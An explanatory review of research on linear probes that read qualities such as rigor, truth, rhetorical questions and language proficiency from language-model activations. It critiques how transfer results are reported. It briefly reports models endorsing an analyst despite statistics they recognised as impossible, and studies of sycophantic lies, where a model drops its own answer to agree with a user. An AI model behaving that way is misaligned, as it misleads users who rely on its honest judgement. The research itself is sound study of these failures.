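The flaws in the other two subjects take more knowledge to spot. In marketing, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a test that compares the actual division with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In public health, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical measurements, although the highest published correlation for such data is about 0.87.

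### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

Pradhan and Goley first gave each model the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. All six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the impossible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model identified the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim, so although they could name a flaw when there was one, these rates don't show that they could tell good statistics from bad.

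In the full conversations, the researchers measured the analyst's influence by comparing the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ with the analyst's figure $a$ and the average $c$ of the other sources:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}.$$

This source preference index is 0 if the model follows the other sources and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. Suppose the analyst reports 75% and the others report 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. A model that answers 70% then has an index of (70 − 46)/(75 − 46) = 0.83.

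When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics had nearly as much influence as valid ones. The index for Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, with 0.48 and 0.58. Overall, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid statistics added to a sound method. For example, if valid statistics raised the index from 0.40 to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47. Impossible statistics should have lowered the index, because they are a reason to distrust the analyst.

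The 74% combines three quite different situations, which a second measure makes visible. This measure is the analyst's share of the total influence of all four sources:

- In venture capital, where the flaw is easiest to spot, the analyst's share for Opus was 60% with the method alone, 72% with valid statistics and 60% with impossible ones. Opus gave the impossible interval no credit, though it did not penalise the analyst for it either.
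- In marketing, the models rarely identified the flaw even in isolation, so they may simply have lacked the knowledge to discount it.
- In public health, Opus identified the impossible correlation in 96% of its reviews, yet the analyst's share was higher with that correlation (84%) than with a valid one (75%). This is the clearest case of a model failing to use what it knows.

Models that identified the problem in conversation often endorsed the analyst anyway. Opus questioned the impossible interval in 15% of its reasoning on venture capital, but still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those cases.

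Pradhan and Goley also tried adding a checklist of specific checks to the prompt, such as whether an interval is too narrow for its sample. They conclude that it made models generally sceptical rather than discerning, because every model that discounted impossible statistics also discounted valid ones. But Opus and GPT-5.4 discounted the impossible statistics more. The checklist lowered the index for Opus by 0.39 with impossible statistics and 0.18 with valid ones, and for GPT-5.4 by 0.22 and 0.04. Some models can therefore partly separate the two when told what to check. This fits Chi and colleagues' finding that essay marks are easier to recover from a model's activations when the prompt asks for an evaluation.

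### Probes for the method and for the numbers

The researchers then trained difference-of-means probes on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, using the activation at the last token of the conversation. They labeled each conversation by the version of the analyst's message it contained, not by the model's answer. They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, giving six combinations of training and test subject. The table shows the average AUROC at layer 8 of 64.

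| What the probe had to separate | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and unsuitable methods, both with statistics | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Sound and unsuitable methods, both without statistics | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Statistics present and absent, sound method | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Statistics present and absent, unsuitable method | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Valid and impossible statistics, same method | 0.52 | 0.56 |

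Pradhan and Goley conclude that both models have a general representation of how an analysis is presented, but not of whether its numbers are possible. They chose layer 8 because the methodology probes transferred best there, which favours those probes somewhat. But the probes for numeric validity did not exceed 0.60 at any layer, and a small neural network did no better than the linear probe.

The information can be present even when a probe fails to transfer. Within venture capital, a probe on OLMo separated valid from impossible intervals with an AUROC of 0.995, even in the full conversation. But the impossible version also has two extra decimal places and an added p-value, so the probe could have done as well by detecting only the extra digits, without relating the interval to the sample size.

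### A reversal hidden by the reported average

When the models processed the analyst's claim alone, the probes for numeric validity appeared to transfer well. Pradhan and Goley report average scores of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, and say that this signal collapses to chance in the full conversation. However, these averages are not AUROCs. For each combination, the researchers took the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. The original values are quite different:

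| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Marketing | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Marketing | Venture capital | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Venture capital | Public health | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Marketing | Public health | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Public health | Venture capital | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Public health | Marketing | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These values average about 0.40 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranked every pair in the wrong order. Suppose a probe should give impossible statistics higher scores than valid ones, but two impossible ones score 1 and 2 while two valid ones score 5 and 6. The AUROC is 0, and subtracting it from 1 gives a perfect 1.

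The subtraction is harmless if the only question is whether the two groups differ along the probe's direction, but it hides a total failure if the probe is meant to work as a detector. Someone applying the public-health probe to marketing reports would flag every valid statistic and pass every impossible one. They would need labelled marketing reports to know that the scores should be reversed, and transfer is meant to avoid that need. Taking the larger value also makes random variation look like success, because 0.45 and 0.55 both become 0.55.

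The reversal may come from the size of the numbers. In venture capital and marketing, the impossible versions contain extremely small p-values. In public health, the impossible version contains a larger correlation, 0.97 instead of 0.71. A direction that tracked small numbers would transfer between the first two subjects and reverse in the third, as these directions did. The results therefore don't show that either model has a general representation of numeric validity, even when it processes the claim alone.

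Pradhan and Goley apply the stricter standard elsewhere in the same paper. To test whether the methodology probes merely detected jargon, they trained a classifier on the share of technical terms in the analyst's message. Its AUROC averaged 0.917 across subjects under the larger-value rule, but its actual average was 0.333, because the unsuitable methods contain more jargon than the sound ones in two subjects and less in the third. They rightly conclude that jargon density does not transfer, and by the same standard, numeric validity does not transfer either.

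### What the methodology probe may have found

The methodology probes transferred without any such correction, which is a much stronger result. However, the comparison between method and numbers is uneven. Pradhan and Goley replaced the whole description to change the method, but only one p-value in marketing and two characters in public health to change the validity of the statistics. Several more messages follow the analyst's in the conversation, so a two-character change may be hard to detect at the last token, regardless of its meaning.

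The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because adding a short set of statistics to a sound method produced a difference that transferred at 0.85 in OLMo. A fairer comparison would still include small changes that ruin the method, such as replacing "regions assigned at random" with "regions chosen by their managers". If the methodology probe missed that change, it would be detecting the general character of the description rather than the soundness of the method.

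Pradhan and Goley checked for three surface cues:

- **Length.** The unsuitable methods have shorter descriptions, and length alone separated the two groups within subjects with a pooled AUROC of 0.81. After the researchers removed the direction associated with length from OLMo's activations, the methodology probes still averaged 0.79 across subjects, down from 0.92.
- **Shared words.** The descriptions of unsuitable methods have at most 17% of their words in common from one subject to another.
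- **Jargon.** After the researchers removed the direction associated with jargon density, the average was 0.93 in Qwen and 0.89 in OLMo.

These checks make simple explanations less likely, but they don't rule out that a probe detects how many numbers a description contains. The sound descriptions contain more numbers in all three subjects. Apart from the estimate and its statistics, the sound method has two numbers in venture capital and five each in marketing and public health, while every unsuitable method has one. In marketing, the sound analysis gives the number of regions, the lengths of two periods and the sizes of two groups, while the unsuitable one gives only a sample size. Because this difference is in the same direction in every subject, a probe that detected it would transfer. The check for shared words ignored digits, and the probes for the presence of statistics suggest that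 both models encode something about the numbers in a message. Adding irrelevant numbers to the unsuitable descriptions would test this explanation.

The methodology probe arguably did find part of rigor. Choosing a method that suits the question is an important part of sound research, and a controlled experiment across regions is a better way to measure an advertisement's effect than the study's alternative. Pradhan and Goley accept that the probe may track whether the method is appropriate, and the models' reviews make this plausible. When reviewing the claim alone, all six models usually identified the unsuitable methods with statistics as misapplied or incoherent.

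The reply is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it, because each method appears with only one question. The probe could have learned to score certain kinds of description highly whatever the question. Appropriateness depends on both the method and the question, so a better design would swap the methods between questions. A regional experiment suits a question about advertising but not one about the accuracy of a blood test, and the reverse is true of a method for assessing blood tests. If changing the question reversed which of the two descriptions scored higher, the probe would be tracking something close to appropriateness. The experiment also used only three sound methods and three unsuitable ones, which is very few for a claim about methodology in general.

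### Whether the model uses the description

To find out how the analyst's presentation affects the estimate, Pradhan and Goley used causal tracing, a relative of the patching that Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment. They added random noise to the tokens describing the method and statistics, which changed the model's estimate. They then restored the original activations at one layer and one part of the text at a time, and measured how much of the original estimate returned:

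$$\rho = \frac{E_{\text{restored}} - E_{\text{noisy}}}{E_{\text{clean}} - E_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

$E$ is the expected first digit of the estimate. If $E$ is 7 in the clean run, 5 with noise and 6.5 after restoration, then $\rho$ is 0.75, so restoring the activations recovered three quarters of the effect.

In Qwen, the tokens describing the method and statistics mattered most in the lower layers, and the last token became most important at around layers 46 to 52. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical, which matches the similar estimates the two versions produced. The presentation had a large effect when no other source agreed with the analyst and almost none when most did. A partial replication in OLMo showed the same general pattern.

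The tracing shows that the model uses the description of the analysis, but not that it uses the direction found by the methodology probe, because the researchers restored whole activations, including everything else the description conveys. Steering along the probe's direction would be a more specific test. One reason to doubt that the model uses this direction is that OLMo, whose methodology probe reached 0.92, picked the analyst as most credible 78% of the time when the analyst used an unsuitable method with statistics.

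The methodology signal also weakened as the models reasoned. By the token after the end of the reasoning, the probe's average AUROC was down to 0.71 in OLMo, compared with 0.92 before the reasoning began. In Qwen it was 0.64, compared with 0.83. Pradhan and Goley interpret this as reasoning eroding the distinction between sound and unsuitable methods. The later token may instead mainly reflect the model's own conclusions, in a form that the probe does not capture. In either case, activations from before the model starts to reason would be better for scoring a text's methodology.

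### Published papers and their readers

The analyst's messages are only a few sentences long. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) studied published papers instead, with a sparse autoencoder rather than a linear probe. Gemma models wrote three-sentence summaries of computer science papers, and the study recorded which features were active in each summary. A decision tree then used these features to separate the top quarter of papers from the bottom quarter on three measures.

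Average accuracy was 68% for citations, 75% for the journal's rank and 73% for the journal's h-index, another measure of citations. Guessing would give 50%. A conventional text classifier scored 65%, 81% and 83%, so the features had no general advantage over the text itself.

Some of the useful features concern methods, such as randomised controlled trials and statistical terms. McCoubrey and colleagues take these as evidence that the models recognise cues of methodological rigor. But a feature for randomised trials can be active whether or not the trial was well run. Other useful features correspond to literature reviews, popular technologies, mobile-phone standards and academic phrasing, which can affect citations without making a study sounder. The researchers acknowledge that their three measures are imperfect proxies for quality.

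Replacing citations with readers' ratings would not remove the problem, because the appearance of rigor can influence readers too. Eriksson (*The nonsense math effect*, 2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One, chosen at random, ended with an irrelevant equation from another paper. The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. The effect was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and there was no sign of it among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

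Irrelevant neuroscience can have a similar effect. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original 2008 study, in which Weisberg and colleagues added sentences about the brain to good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The additions made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to neuroscience experts. In their own online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues also found that the additions raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Participants at every level still preferred the good explanations, though by a surprisingly small margin. A probe trained on non-specialists' ratings of rigor would therefore probably learn a mixture of soundness and scientific vocabulary.

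### Reasoning with checkable flaws

Logic and mathematics offer labels that don't depend on a reader's impression. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, even if every statement in it is false. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid.

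The models often confused validity with the truth of the conclusion. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning first, its accuracy on valid arguments was 100% if the conclusion was true but only 61% if it was false. On invalid arguments, its accuracy was 68% with true conclusions and 98% with false ones. True conclusions raised accuracy by 39 percentage points on valid arguments and lowered it by 31 points on invalid ones, an average bias of 35 points.

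The same confusion appeared in the activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed one difference-of-means direction for validity and another for plausibility (their term for the truth of a statement). In their two main models, the cosine similarity between these directions averaged between 0.48 and 0.64, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 between validity and two unrelated distinctions. Steering with the plausibility direction also changed the models' verdicts on validity.

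Part of this similarity could come from the labels. The researchers grouped the arguments by the models' own classifications, so if a model is biased toward classifying arguments with true conclusions as valid, its "valid" group will contain more true conclusions. The labels can't easily explain the whole result, because the directions were about as similar when the models reasoned first, although reasoning greatly reduced this bias.

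A probe for rigor could similarly give higher scores to papers whose conclusions the model represents as plausible. Its builder should therefore include sound studies with surprising results and unsound studies with expected ones. Steering may also reduce the overlap inside the model. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on the plausibility task from the average on the validity task and steered with the difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the average bias from 35 points to 7 without reducing accuracy.

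In mathematics, a correct answer can similarly hide bad reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions but kept the answers, for example by deleting an essential step or shuffling the steps. Nine leading models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. When the models graded the damaged solutions, Claude Fable 5 did best, recognising 83% as flawed, while GPT-5 recognised 52%. In a comparison on easier problems, people recognised 75%.

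Sun and colleagues then trained linear probes on open-weight models. The activations contained some information about whether reasoning was valid, but they did not reliably represent the damaged solutions as invalid. When they replaced the activations for the correct final answer with those for a wrong one, both the models' verdicts and the activations often changed. A probe trained on ordinary good and bad solutions could therefore succeed largely by detecting whether the answer is right. For an empirical study, which has no answer key, the nearest equivalent might be detecting whether the result agrees with what the model learned in training.

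Even a probe trained to predict correctness may do only slightly better than a classifier that uses simple features of the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, a more powerful probe than a linear one, to predict whether a model's mathematical reasoning would end in a correct answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 in both models tested. A classifier using only eleven text features, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

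The same study also tested whether probes could locate the step after which the model could no longer recover. No single probe did this better than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning. An editor who wants to know where an argument fails would need more than a probe that gives the whole text a low score.

Probes for bad reasoning can also depend heavily on the subject. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a logistic probe on a small Qwen model detected wrong mathematical reasoning with an AUROC of 0.955. The probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on commonsense questions.

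## Whether probes from different texts find the same quality

Two probes for the same quality can both work well and still pick out different texts. This may be because a word like "speculative" covers several things, such as rumours, forecasts and bold scientific conjectures, and each probe learns whichever kind its training texts contain. If so, there is no single quality for a probe to find. Studies of rhetorical questions and language proficiency support this explanation, but studies of truth suggest that a model can have a shared direction as well as others that apply only to some kinds of text.

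### Rhetorical questions on two websites

Yao and colleagues used 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet before it, and 971 questions from Reddit, each with the paragraph around it. Annotators had labelled every question as rhetorical or informational. For each site, the researchers fitted a difference-of-means probe, a logistic probe and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. The logistic probe and the support vector machine gave almost the same direction.

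Probes trained on one site still worked fairly well on the other (an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8), so they had detected something common to both. But the directions from the two sites had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4. When a probe from each site ranked the same questions, the two rankings were only moderately correlated, often at 0.5 or lower in the deeper layers. The rankings differed most over which questions were the most rhetorical. Of the questions in the top fifth of at least one ranking, often fewer than 20% were in the top fifth of both.

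AUROC can't reveal this kind of disagreement, because it ignores the order of texts within a class. Suppose an editor has eight texts. Two are cautious conjectures and two are confident advertisements with no evidence, so four are speculative. The other four are settled. Two probes rank them from most to least speculative:

| Rank | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture 1 | Advertisement 1 |
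| 2 | Conjecture 2 | Advertisement 2 |
| 3 | Settled text 1 | Settled text 1 |
| 4 | Advertisement 1 | Conjecture 1 |
| 5 | Advertisement 2 | Conjecture 2 |
| 6–8 | Settled texts 2–4 | Settled texts 2–4 |

Each probe ranks two speculative texts above all four settled texts and the other two above three of them, so both probes have an AUROC of (4 + 4 + 3 + 3)/16 = 0.875. But one probe ranks the two conjectures highest and the other ranks the two advertisements highest, so an editor with time to check only two texts would check different ones depending on the probe.

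The Reddit test set has 484 questions, so each probe's top fifth contains about 97. An overlap of 20% means that the two probes share 32 questions, while random rankings would share about 19. If 63% of the test questions are rhetorical, as in the whole Reddit collection, two probes that rank every rhetorical question above every informational one but order the rhetorical questions in unrelated ways would share about 31, an overlap of 19%. So an overlap just under 20% is about what you would get from probes that agree on whether a question is rhetorical but not on how rhetorical it is. The labels recorded only yes or no, so they gave the probes no information about degree.

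### What each probe favoured

Yao and colleagues looked at the Reddit questions that each difference-of-means direction ranked highest in one layer of Qwen3-32B. The Reddit direction gave high ranks to questions that move a long argument forward. Its top-ranked passage was about human self-importance, and "Who but us cares?" and two more questions each opened a new step in it. Its second-ranked passage used "Why not?" to introduce an explanation of why fan-fiction writers borrow popular characters. The Twitter direction ranked that passage only 108th.

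Short, abrupt questions tended to score high on the Twitter direction. Its top-ranked text, a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke in the form of a question, ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The third-ranked text opened with "Wait, what?" The second wasn't rhetorical, according to the annotators. Its writer wanted to know why some relatives were asking for visitation rights, and the question apparently scored high for its form alone.

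These examples, though only the first few in each list, suggest that the two probes learned different kinds of rhetorical question. The researchers also found that the top 1% of questions averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction, which fits the idea that the Reddit direction responds more to extended arguments. But both figures are more than twice the Reddit average of 59, so length may have influenced both directions.

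Some of the disagreement could also be noise. Probes fitted to the same site by different methods disagreed about the top fifth, so changing the site can't be the only cause. The Reddit training set is small, with 384 questions, and estimating a direction reliably takes more data than reaching a good AUROC. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this with difference-of-means probes for 1,036 concepts. With eight stories on each side, the typical probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions for the same concept, fitted to separate sets of stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

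Those were synthetic stories written in matched pairs, so real questions from Reddit probably need more examples. Fitting two probes to separate halves of the Reddit questions would show how much probes disagree when their texts come from the same source. Until someone does this, the difference in the kinds of question each direction favoured is stronger evidence for separate qualities than the low cosine similarities are.

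### Language proficiency in nine collections

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* uses graded labels and many more sources. Its data are 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine corpora (collections of texts) in seven languages. Each essay has a level on the European scale, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). The researchers instructed seven embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, to assess each essay's level. They then trained three kinds of linear probe and two kinds of nonlinear probe on the activations.

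They tested the probes on new essays from the same corpora, and then on a corpus left out of training. For comparison, they trained a conventional classifier on three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The table shows the QWK, averaged over all models, layers and kinds of probe.

| | Same corpora | Unseen corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
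| Three surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Lead of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On an unseen corpus, the average probe was barely better than counting words and letters. Nonlinear probes also did much worse on unseen corpora, so the linearity of the probes doesn't explain the failure.

The researchers think the probes learned the peculiarities of each corpus. For example, 775 of the 806 essays in the Italian corpus are at level A2 or B1, so a probe that only recognised Italian could guess nearly every essay's level to within one step. Recognising Italian would not help it with a corpus in Estonian. The corpora also define proficiency differently. In one, the level is the average of three raters' judgements, while in another it comes from the course the student was taking.

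The averages somewhat understate the result because they include models and layers that work badly. On unseen corpora, a linear regression probe on one model, E5-Large, averaged 0.446 across layers and reached 0.520 at its best layer, compared with 0.336 for the surface features. Picking the best layer after the test inflates the 0.520 figure but doesn't affect the 0.446 average. So some information about proficiency transferred, at least in that model.

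The surface classifier also lost 0.110 on unseen corpora, so part of the probes' loss is probably due to the test being harder. Chi and colleagues' essay-scoring probes lost less on new assignments, but all the essays came from similar groups of American students.

### What breaks a probe for correct medical answers

A new corpus usually changes the style, the subject and how people made the examples, all at once. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) separates these changes for the correctness of answers to medical questions, a quality with an answer key.

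They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four registers (textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's shorthand and casual internet writing) while keeping the medical fact the same. For example, a question about the usual cause of right-sided heart failure became "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" in shorthand.

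The researchers trained logistic probes on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked the model whether the answer was correct. On new textbook questions, the average AUROC was 0.775. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | AUROC lost |
|---|---|
| Another register | about 0.10 |
| Medical specialties absent from training | 0.03 |
| MMLU-medical, another set of exam questions | 0.12 |
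| MedMCQA, questions from Indian medical entrance exams | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly still work when the register or specialty changes but can fail on another corpus. However, their figure for register understates the loss, because they picked the best layer separately for each register. When they picked one layer using textbook questions alone, which is close to how they tested the other corpora, the loss from changing register was 0.16. That is more than the loss on MMLU-medical and not far below the loss on MedMCQA.

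The probes' failure on MedMCQA has to do with the answers, not the format of the questions. When Claude expanded 100 of the terse questions into patient histories like those in MedQA but kept the answers word for word, the AUROC stayed at 0.56. When Claude also rewrote the answers in the style of the training texts, the AUROC rose to 0.73. Mishra and colleagues suspect the original answers caused trouble because the exam's writers designed the wrong ones to mislead. Alternatively, Claude's rewriting may have left small differences between right and wrong answers, which a probe trained on Claude's other rewrites could detect. Such differences can't fully explain the probes' success, because the probes averaged 0.65 on MMLU-medical, which Claude hadn't rewritten.

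These losses occurred even though the label, correctness, meant the same thing everywhere. An answer is as correct in slang as in textbook prose, so a probe that judges the two versions differently has made an error. With rigor, a different score is less clearly an error. Rewriting a methods section as a casual post may remove details that readers need to judge the study, so a lower score for the post might be right.

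A second corpus also brings new judges, who may apply a different standard. Reviewers of clinical trials may call a paper rigorous if it uses random assignment and large samples, while reviewers of mathematics mean that the proofs have no gaps. A probe may therefore fail to transfer between the two fields because the label means something different in each. For these reasons, probes for subjective qualities may well transfer worse than probes for medical correctness, although nobody has made the same comparison for speculativeness or rigor. Transfer isn't always poor, since Du and colleagues found a stable sentiment direction across very different events.

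### The dispute over truth probes

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether a probe for true statements generalizes beyond its training statements. The failures on negated statements that Yetman discusses are some of the evidence that it doesn't. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions from most pairs of tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions.

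Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer and model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained on simple statements without "not". Probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements in almost exactly the wrong order, with an AUROC near 0, while probes from the middle layers generalised well to them. Accuracy on the training task would not reveal this difference, because it was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for affirmative statements and the direction for statements in general are more alike in more capable models.

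Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked whether wording could explain the successful cases by training a classifier on short sequences of letters and words from the same statements as the published probes. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, this classifier was 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe's success on them shows little. But on statements about Spanish–English translations, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing. The probes trained on the number statements reached 97% on the translations, so they had learned something other than the wording of the number statements.

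Garg proposes measuring how much of the available room above such a classifier a probe fills:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe's score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

The floor is the score that simple features of the text can reach, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full text. For the translations, with a ceiling of 1, the probe closes (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the gap between them. The same formula gives the average proficiency probe 0.25 on familiar corpora and 0.06 on unseen ones. Both proficiency shares are somewhat too small, because human raters disagree and the true ceiling is therefore below 1, but they still show that transfer can be excellent for one quality and very poor for another.

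### A shared direction with local ones

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both sides of the dispute are partly right. They propose that a model contains some truth directions that work for nearly all kinds of statement, some for a few kinds, and some for only one. A probe trained on a single kind of statement finds a mixture of these directions, so it may transfer badly even though a general direction exists.

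One study trained logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statements, including facts about the world, events in fiction and logical inferences. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user, and on a task where the user tells the model to be dishonest, so that true statements violate the user's expectations. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them.

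To separate the general directions from the local ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then did the same for directions shared by only some kinds of statement. Finally, they trained a separate probe on each kind, using what was left of the activations. These probes were still accurate on their own kind of statement but close to guessing on the others, so some of the model's information about truth was useful for only a single kind.

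Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar division for other concepts. Some of a model's vectors for a concept were nearly orthogonal between open questions and multiple choice, while others changed less.

Ying and colleagues also object to using ordinary cosine similarity as evidence that two probes have found different things. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A difference between two probes along a direction where the texts barely vary has almost no effect on their scores, but it can lower their cosine similarity considerably. The researchers therefore used a weighted version:

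$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test texts' activations, which describes how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts.

Suppose two probes have the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the texts have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the probes would rank most texts in a similar order. In the experiments on truth, the weighted similarity predicted how well a probe would transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for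 the ordinary similarity.

This weakens any argument that relies on low cosine similarities, including those between the Twitter and Reddit directions. It doesn't refute Yao and colleagues' argument, because they also compared the rankings directly, and a correlation of 0.5 between two rankings is modest however the directions are measured.

### Whether varied training recovers the shared part

A probe can work on all of its training sources without having found a quality they share. Suppose speculative medical texts differ from settled ones only in the first dimension of the activations, and speculative business texts only in the second. A probe with the direction (1, 1) will detect both, although the two differences are unrelated. It will fail on history texts if the difference there lies only in a third dimension. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can combine many unrelated differences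 in this way.

Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction might be a combination of this kind, and their steering results give this some support. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, most of the local directions made the correct answer slightly more likely relative to a wrong one, while the general direction made it slightly less likely. A combined direction could still help sort texts from the sources used in training, but only a test on a source left out of training can show whether it will work on new ones.

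*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes such a test for probes that detect correct answers. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on three datasets together and testing on a fourth improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models, by 23 to 42 percentage points in the three whose gains the paper describes in detail. Since the probes had no examples from the test dataset, memorising a separate direction for each source can't explain the gain. In the older GPT-2, the average AUROC only rose from 0.500 to 0.503, so the model also has to contain something that the datasets share.

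Varying only the style had a smaller effect. When Mishra and colleagues trained on all four registers, the average AUROC on the three non-textbook registers rose by 0.061. The gain was largest for doctors' shorthand, at more than 0.12 in two of the models. But averaged over all four registers, the mixed probe scored 0.729, almost the same as the 0.728 scored by a probe trained only on the patients' versions.

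The evidence is less encouraging for the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot, a quality closer to speculativeness because it depends partly on judgement. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for harmfulness with classifiers that use only the words or the length of the request. On XSTest, which supplied the training requests, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's in four models. On OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors, the lead fell to 0.11, 0.03 and 0.06 in three of the models but did not shrink in the fourth, where it was 0.20. The probes also flagged as harmful 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are not.

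The most favourable results come from Scherbakov and colleagues. For each of their 1,036 concepts, two language models wrote 1,000 stories that express the concept and 1,000 that express its opposite. The stories cover five languages and ten genres, from diaries to news reports. Both stories in a pair start from the same situation, which keeps the topic constant. When the researchers trained on all but one language, genre or writing model and tested on the one left out, the median AUROC was at least 0.993. These tests show that a direction can identify a concept despite large changes in wording, but all the stories came from the same pipeline and followed the same instructions about what each concept means.

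The researchers tested the directions on real text by searching 128,000 chatbot conversations and 128,000 web passages for each concept. Another language model then checked the highest-scoring texts. It confirmed at least one example for every concept, and at least 64 for about 90% of them. This is good evidence that the directions work on ordinary writing. It doesn't show that they find every kind of example, because a probe can return only correct examples and still miss whole categories. Both probes in the ranking example would pass this check on their top two texts.

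One of these concept pairs, intellectual honesty about limits versus overclaiming, is close to speculativeness. Steering Qwen3-8B towards overclaiming made it call itself "the ultimate genius". A direction that responds to boasting might miss a modestly worded paper whose conclusions go far beyond its data. Scoring boastful texts and papers of this kind along the direction would test whether the model represents them as the same thing.

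## How contrastive examples determine what a probe learns

A probe learns from whatever differences separate its two sets of training texts, whether or not its builder intended them. If the speculative texts are also longer, more hedged and more often about medicine, the probe's direction will partly reflect length, hedging and medical content. Experiments on other concepts show how large this effect can be and which controls can detect it.

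### How a hedge gets into the direction

Suppose a model represents a text as a sum of features, such as a hedge or a medical topic, each with its own direction $v_k$ and a strength $f_k(x)$ that depends on the text. The difference-of-means probe is then

$$w = \sum_k \big(\bar f_k^{\,+} - \bar f_k^{\,-}\big)\,v_k,$$

where the bars are averages over the texts with and without the quality. A feature that is equally common in both sets drops out. Every other feature stays in, whether or not it has anything to do with the quality.

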